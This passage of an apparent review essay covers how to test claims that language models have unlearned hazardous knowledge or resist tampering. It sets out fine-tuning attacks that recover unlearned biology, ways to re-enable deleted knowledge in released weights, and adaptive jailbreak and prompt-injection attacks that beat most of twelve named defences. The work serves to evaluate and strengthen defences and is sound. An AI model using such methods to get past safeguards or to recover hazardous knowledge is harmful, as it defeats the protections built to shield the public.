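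*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a case where the two models matched. Its design, NULLs, makes deletion possible by changing how a model trains. Some neurons are active on every document. Each source, such as an article or a group of related documents, also activates its own fixed selection from a pool of other neurons, called sinks. When a fact appears in only one source, training on other documents keeps disturbing what the shared neurons learn about it, but disturbs that source's sinks much less. The model therefore tends to store the fact in those sinks, and a developer can unlearn the source by no longer activating them.

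Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and a reference model on the web text alone. With the books' sinks off, they fine-tuned the first model on some passages and measured how well it predicted others. It improved at almost the same rate as the reference model. An ordinary model unlearned with NPO improved much faster, and fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 10 steps. Optimised prompts were also about as effective on the model with its sinks off as on the reference model.

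The same approach worked on single articles in a model trained on about 6 million Wikipedia pages. Turning off an article's sinks removed facts the model had learned only from that article, but kept facts that a retrained model could still infer or had learned elsewhere. The model performed about as well as an ordinary model on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0% against 55.5%.

This is much better evidence of unlearning than a low score, but the method doesn't work on a model already trained in the usual way. Developers must also decide what counts as a source before training, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a request that cuts across those sources. They tested no model larger than 1 billion parameters.

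The attacks also targeted a model whose sinks were off but still present. If a developer released those weights, anyone who knew the source's identifier could turn its sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues say that a developer can instead set the neurons permanently to zero. In the Wikipedia model, each article uses 100 of 8,000 sink neurons, so two articles share about one neuron on average, and deleting one article should do little damage to any other. To support a claim about released weights, researchers would need to attack the model with those neurons set to zero.

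Few developers can retrain a large model just to run a control, so most would need a substitute of the kind Yoon and colleagues accept. A substitute that already contains some of the forget-set knowledge will make the attack seem to add more knowledge than it does, and one that is generally weaker than the unlearned model will make ordinary learning look like recovery.

### Do the scores track the knowledge?

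Even a well-designed comparison depends on the measure it uses. *OpenUnlearning* tested twelve common measures on small Llama models, 30 trained on material about 20 TOFU authors and 30 not. The training material took varied forms, such as biographies and reworded questions, so that familiar wording alone wouldn't be enough for a measure to succeed.

The first column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A useless measure would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. For unlearned models that had passed the measure, the other columns show how well that result held up after compression to 4 bits and after relearning, which is scored by $R$.

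| Measure | Separates the two groups | Holds after compression | Holds after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, using prediction error | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest, did best overall. Word overlap, which many unlearning papers use, ranks a pair of models in the wrong order about one time in five.

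A measure can score high in the first column and still fail to detect suppression. None of those 60 models had undergone unlearning, so they either had the knowledge and showed it or had never had it. The truth ratio was the best of the twelve at telling these groups apart, but the unlearned models it passed often relearned much faster than the reference. A researcher could therefore cite the 0.95 as proof that the truth ratio is reliable while using it to detect suppression, which it does badly.

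The ranking may not carry over to other models either. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test on a model that handles both images and text. Two measures of word overlap, BLEU and ROUGE-L, ranked highest overall. Min-K%++, a form of membership inference, ranked last, as it did in *OpenUnlearning*.

Cho and colleagues show that TOFU's forget quality, which is based on the truth ratio, can be badly misleading. They report it as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is zero. After gradient ascent on two authors, the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still gave some of the original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The score didn't reflect this remaining knowledge because it is calculated from paraphrases of the correct answers, while unlearning had targeted the original wording.

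A score of −5.03 is still a clear failure, with a p-value of about 0.00001, so it would be a mistake to treat the improvement as progress. When Cho and colleagues used the original answers instead of paraphrases, the score fell to −31.05. That looks too low for a test on 40 questions, where even two sets of ratios with no overlap give only about −22.7. Still, the repeated answers leave little doubt that the model retained the information.

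IHL, another unlearning method, is a worse example. With 20 authors to forget, its forget quality was close to perfect and the model stayed generally useful. But when asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the model repeated "the" over and over instead of making a sensible guess, as a reference model would.

To catch such cases, Cho and colleagues propose FADE, which compares whole distributions of replies. They sample 100 replies to each question from both the unlearned model and the reference, and check how probable each model finds the other's replies:

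$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{unl}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

Two identical models score zero. Because training involves chance, Cho and colleagues also compared reference models with one another to see how low an unlearned model could reasonably score. None of the five methods they tested on TOFU scored that low, and gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further from the reference as unlearning went on.

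The same problem appeared in image generators. After ESD was used to unlearn Monet's style, a classifier found no Monet in any of the generated images, a perfect score. But FADE rose from 84.4 to 180.9 after unlearning, while two reference models differed by only 0.27. When prompted for Monet, the references produced images in a consistent wrong style, while the unlearned model produced images with hardly any style.

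FADE measures how far a model's behavior is from that of a reference model that never saw the data. It can understate forgetting, the opposite weakness to that of a simple forgetting score. A model that outputs gibberish gets a high value even if every trace of the data is gone, so a high value doesn't show that anyone could recover the knowledge. Attacks are still necessary to find out what knowledge remains.

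Averages can also hide failures on particular examples. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, found that a model can match a retrained one in accuracy and still treat individual examples differently. They chose examples likely to leave traces. Their attack identified up to 54% of the unlearned short text sequences while wrongly flagging 1% of those the model had never seen. The rate would be lower for randomly chosen text, but the data a person asks a company to delete may well be the kind that leaves traces.

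## Proposed standards for attacks and for the wording of claims

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into many of these problems years earlier. Changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to see can make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, and an image changed this way is called an adversarial example. Many teams published defences against such images, but other teams soon broke most of them. Much of the advice on testing language models comes from that experience.

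### Lessons from image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that all claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. The standard attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. The standard attacks then failed, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. New attacks designed to get around this defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

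Adversarial training, one of the other two defences, held up much better. It trains the classifier on adversarial examples and keeps recomputing them as the classifier changes. Under attack, the classifier still correctly labelled 47% of a standard set of small photographs. The defence's developers had already run all the tests for misleading gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend. A defence can therefore survive hostile testing, though 47% is a modest result.

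Adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested, then became normal practice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers used them in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, so the phrase "we tested adaptive attacks" told readers little more than the word "robust". Developers had often missed the weaknesses because they reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

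Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different strategies, so the sample was not random. But they chose them before knowing the results, and they sent their findings to the developers. One team didn't reply, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked.

### Checks that carry over

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this experience into a checklist. It begins with a precise threat model.

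The threat model applies to critics as well as developers. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside it may be useful research but doesn't break the defence. A successful fine-tuning attack therefore doesn't refute a claim about what customers can get from a hosted RMU model, but it counts against the claim that RMU "removes hazardous knowledge".

Within the threat model, the evaluator should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, ask why it would stop existing attacks, and then attack that mechanism. For RMU, that means trying to remove the noise, as Łucki and colleagues did, and for TAR, trying attacks unlike the ones simulated during its training. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it.

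They also recommend doubling the number of search steps in an attack and checking that its success doesn't rise. If it does, the attack stopped too early. They point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Zloczower and colleagues based their longer fine-tuning runs on this check. TAR fails it, since its protection became unreliable when attacks ran for 1,000 steps instead of 500. But the check means something slightly different for fine-tuning than for image attacks. With images, the threat model limits how much the picture may change, and extra steps only search more thoroughly within that limit. In fine-tuning, extra steps also move the weights further and can teach the model new material. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so attack success will always rise eventually.

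Doubling the steps of a fine-tuning attack can show how many steps the protection withstands. To test a claim that it withstands 500 steps, the evaluator should keep the steps and data fixed and try twice as many settings and random seeds. If the attack's best result improves noticeably, the first search was too small.

Another item on the checklist concerns how to combine attacks. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half of the test questions, but on different halves. Reporting the better attack gives 50%, while an attacker who can try both succeeds every time. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each example and then averaging:

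$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s_a(i)$$

Here $s_a(i)$ is 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on example $i$ and 0 otherwise. On multiple-choice tests, this rule also counts lucky guesses as successes, so the evaluator would have to score a reference model the same way.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest running any new attack on a model known to be vulnerable, since an attack that fails there is broken. They warn readers not to follow the list mechanically, because some useless defences would pass every item and some of the strongest defences of the time missed at least one.

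### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to twelve language-model defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

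The researchers used three kinds of automated attack, based on gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. Each attack tries some prompts, scores the results and uses the scores to choose the next prompts. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve defences.

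| Defence | How it works | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known kinds of attack | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts activations linked to harmful replies | 100% |
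| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a test for models that use software tools, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on the same test. The two figures for MELON show how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works.

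Circuit Breakers is another name for representation rerouting, which Che and colleagues used to unlearn biology. The best of their five prompt attacks raised the biology score by only two points. Nasr and colleagues tuned a prompt attack that succeeded against the method every time, but they attacked refusals instead of unlearned knowledge, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the method may be more vulnerable to prompt attacks when used for unlearning than the two-point rise suggests.

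Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could break each defence, so their success rates don't measure how much effort an attack takes. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. On a subset of the tests, the human competitors collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison favours the humans because it sets a large group against a single program, but it is still a good reason not to rely on automated attacks alone.

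The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand, because an automated judge can itself be fooled. They also say detectors remain useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers, and a developer could honestly claim that much for a detector.

Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four papers, so they aren't independent endorsements of adaptive attacks. But the attacks are easier to trust than an opinion, since anyone can run the published code.

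### The case for shared tests

Shared test suites make defences easier to compare by running the same tests on every model. HarmBench is one such suite for prompt attacks on refusals, but Hossain and colleagues note that it doesn't cover changes to the weights. Their *TamperBench* covers these changes, as does *TamperTest*, which tracks the model throughout a fine-tuning attack.

*TamperTest* fine-tunes a model for 500 steps and tests it every 100. At each point $t$, it multiplies a safety score by an ability score. Safety, $S$, is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong. Ability, $C$, is its average accuracy on three general tests. The "tamper resistance integral" is the average of the product over the whole run:

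$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

The paper's formula leaves out the division by $T$, but its published scores, which are all below 1, only make sense with it.

Suppose two defended models start with $S = 0.75$ and $C = 0.60$, and the attack eventually lowers $S$ to 0.35. Both models score 0.21 in a test at the end. If the first model's protection fails suddenly at step 50 and the second's at step 400, their average scores over the run are about 0.23 and 0.40. The average therefore reflects how long the protection lasts, which an endpoint test does not measure.

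Multiplying the two scores also stops a broken model from scoring well. The TAR model had an average safety score of 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Random guessing would give 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no valid answer. Its average ability score was 0.144, and it came last of eleven models.

But a model can also score well on this measure because it knew little biology before the attack. An undefended model that gets half of the biology questions wrong throughout the attack and scores 0.65 on ability would have a TRI of 0.325, beating the first defended model above without having resisted anything. In the actual results, Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, came first with 0.358. Comparing each defended model with its own undefended version would largely solve this problem.

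*TamperTest* ranks a Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training slightly above an undefended model, at 0.321 against 0.316. The undefended model is Llama 3.1, a later version, and each benchmark had only 100 questions. The difference is far too small to show that the defence helped.

### Why a fixed suite isn't enough

Once a suite becomes standard, developers will tune their defences to pass it, whether deliberately or by keeping whichever version scores best. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

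*TamperTest* adapts its four attacks from the TAR paper, and all of them update every weight at one learning rate in the main runs. A defence against tampering could therefore do well on *TamperTest* and still fail against LoRA or unfamiliar learning rates, both of which defeated TAR in some of its developers' own tests.

A larger suite of attacks helps, but no fixed list can certify safety against an attack that isn't on it. Random testing can also miss rare failures that an attacker could find by searching deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion.

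It makes sense to run the suite first and adaptive attacks afterwards. If a defence fails the suite, the evaluator has refuted the claim with little effort and can stop. If it passes, the evaluator can use the rest of the budget on attacks aimed at the defence's mechanism. Successful new attacks can go into the next version of the suite, which is practical with *TamperBench* because other researchers can add attacks to it. Keeping some attacks secret, like the one the UK AI Security Institute supplied to Che and colleagues, would make it harder to tune defences to the suite. Papers should also name the version of the suite they used, since passing an old one may mean little after developers have had a year to study it.

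### Cost, skill and knowing when to stop

Thorough testing takes a lot of compute. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG uses 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise one 20-token string. *TamperBench* allows up to 360 attack attempts per model, most of them fine-tuning runs. A small university group may not have enough compute to do either for every model it studies.

Developers can reduce the work of evaluation for everyone by releasing their code and models. When Athalye and colleagues tested the nine ICLR defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. A group with little money can also make a smaller claim. Testing one cheap attack is fine if the group says so in the abstract.

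Good attacks also take skill. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The hard part was deciding which tool suited which defence, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. Nasr and colleagues advise academics to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

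Self-testing is prone to bias because a developer who has spent months on a defence would like the attack to fail. Failed attacks are also easy to misread, as the bug in the original test of RepNoise showed. Outside testing is the best remedy, but it is rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one re-tested earlier defences. Critics also have an interest in the result, because a broken defence makes a good paper. They should therefore contact the developers before publishing, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

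Testing also has no natural stopping point, because the next attack might succeed. For a research paper, it is reasonable to stop when a larger search no longer improves the best attack and the evaluator has tried every promising kind of attack within the threat model. A company deciding whether to release a product has to connect the result to a level of risk.

The UK AI Security Institute has suggested how to do this. In February 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a five-step process for developers of advanced models:

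1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they should stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including any that restrict who can use the system and any that keep the others working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular re-testing, because new attacks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explain why.

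Writing the requirement first makes it harder for a developer to choose a claim to fit its test results. The guidance is voluntary, however, and the developer makes the final decision about its own product.

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (AI Security Institute, 2025) gives a later example that addresses the stopping problem more directly. A hypothetical developer hires people to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort a real attacker would need. It puts this estimate into a model of how many people the effort would deter and how much harm the rest could do. If the predicted risk is below a limit set in advance, the developer can release the system. It keeps testing afterwards, for instance by paying people who report new jailbreaks, and responds if the risk rises.

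This gives testing a clear stopping point, but the answer depends on guesses about how many people would try an attack and how easily they would give up. It also suits hosted models much better than open ones, which a company can't fix after release. For open weights, the developer should estimate the effort before release and assume that attacks will get easier.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) add that companies should publish results from both before and after they apply safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for example, the released version scored zero on biological threats only because it refused to answer.

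### Is robustness in language models too vague to measure?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, doubt that the lessons from image classifiers are enough. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, and the threat model can limit how far each pixel may change, for example to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Prompts for language models have no equally natural limit. People also disagree about which answers are harmful, and even human judges may need expertise to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

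If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the automated judge, both may miss the same harmful replies. The defence would then get a nearly perfect score even though it lets those replies through.

Rando and colleagues consider unlearning and tamper resistance especially difficult. Researchers have moved from deleting particular data points to deleting whole concepts, which have no clear boundaries. They also let the attacker change the model's weights, which often have about a thousand times as many dimensions as the input, and a fine-tuning attack has more settings to get wrong. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers couldn't solve the simpler image problem in a decade, another decade of work on the harder one may produce little real progress.

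One reply is that researchers are finally studying the problems that matter. The limit on pixel changes was always artificial, since a real attacker can change an image in any way that works. Newer language models also seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but say it mostly reflects fewer ordinary failures. They say most models still produce harmful content under a determined attack.

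Rando and colleagues' argument is much stronger against broad words such as "safe" and "robust" than against narrow claims. For example, Deeb and Roger showed that there is a fairly clear answer to whether fine-tuning on some facts brings back other, unrelated facts. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend smaller, well-defined problems for research that aims at scientific understanding. For research on real-world security, they think demonstrating a clear and immediate danger is valuable even if nobody can measure it precisely. They ask researchers to state which of these two kinds of research each paper is doing.

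Success on narrow problems may not carry over to real misuse. WMDP questions are only proxies for hazardous knowledge, and a model could answer all of them wrongly and still help someone build a weapon. A careful claim has to state that limit too.

### Rewriting "our method removes hazardous knowledge"

This sentence has no attacker or budget in it, and it doesn't name a test or anything to compare the result with. Suppose a team has unlearned hazardous biology from a small language model and can afford a reference model trained without the hazardous documents. The numbers below are invented, but a claim could read like this:

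> Our method lowers a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions from 62% to 27%. An attacker who has the weights and knows the method can raise accuracy to 34% by fine-tuning for 500 steps on 4,000 biology texts that do not contain the answers. This is the highest accuracy from 120 runs with different settings and seeds. The same search raises a model trained without the hazardous documents to 33%. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 5. All scores count the most probable answer letter as the model's answer. We did not test written answers, longer training or direct changes to the activations.

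Other researchers can now try to refute the claim. They would succeed if, for example, they stayed within 500 steps, used different texts that also leave out the answers, and got 55% from the unlearned model but only 34% from the reference. The same result after 5,000 steps would not refute the claim, which already allows for that limit.

The reference model matters most for interpreting the result, because it shows that a model without the knowledge reaches nearly the same score after the same training. If the team can't train a reference model, it should say so and not suggest that the knowledge is gone.

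The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test. No statistical formula can account for attacks that nobody tried. The interval is also consistent with a real difference of a few points, so even this result wouldn't justify "removes". The team could say at most that it found no sign of leftover knowledge within these limits.

Few people would put the whole paragraph in an abstract, but they could write, "In 500-step fine-tuning attacks, the unlearned model relearned biology about as slowly as a model that had never studied it." A team that measured only the drop from 62% to 27% could say that its method "lowers accuracy on WMDP biology questions when users ask them directly". This claim is shorter than many in published abstracts, and it would remain true even if someone later recovered the knowledge by fine-tuning.
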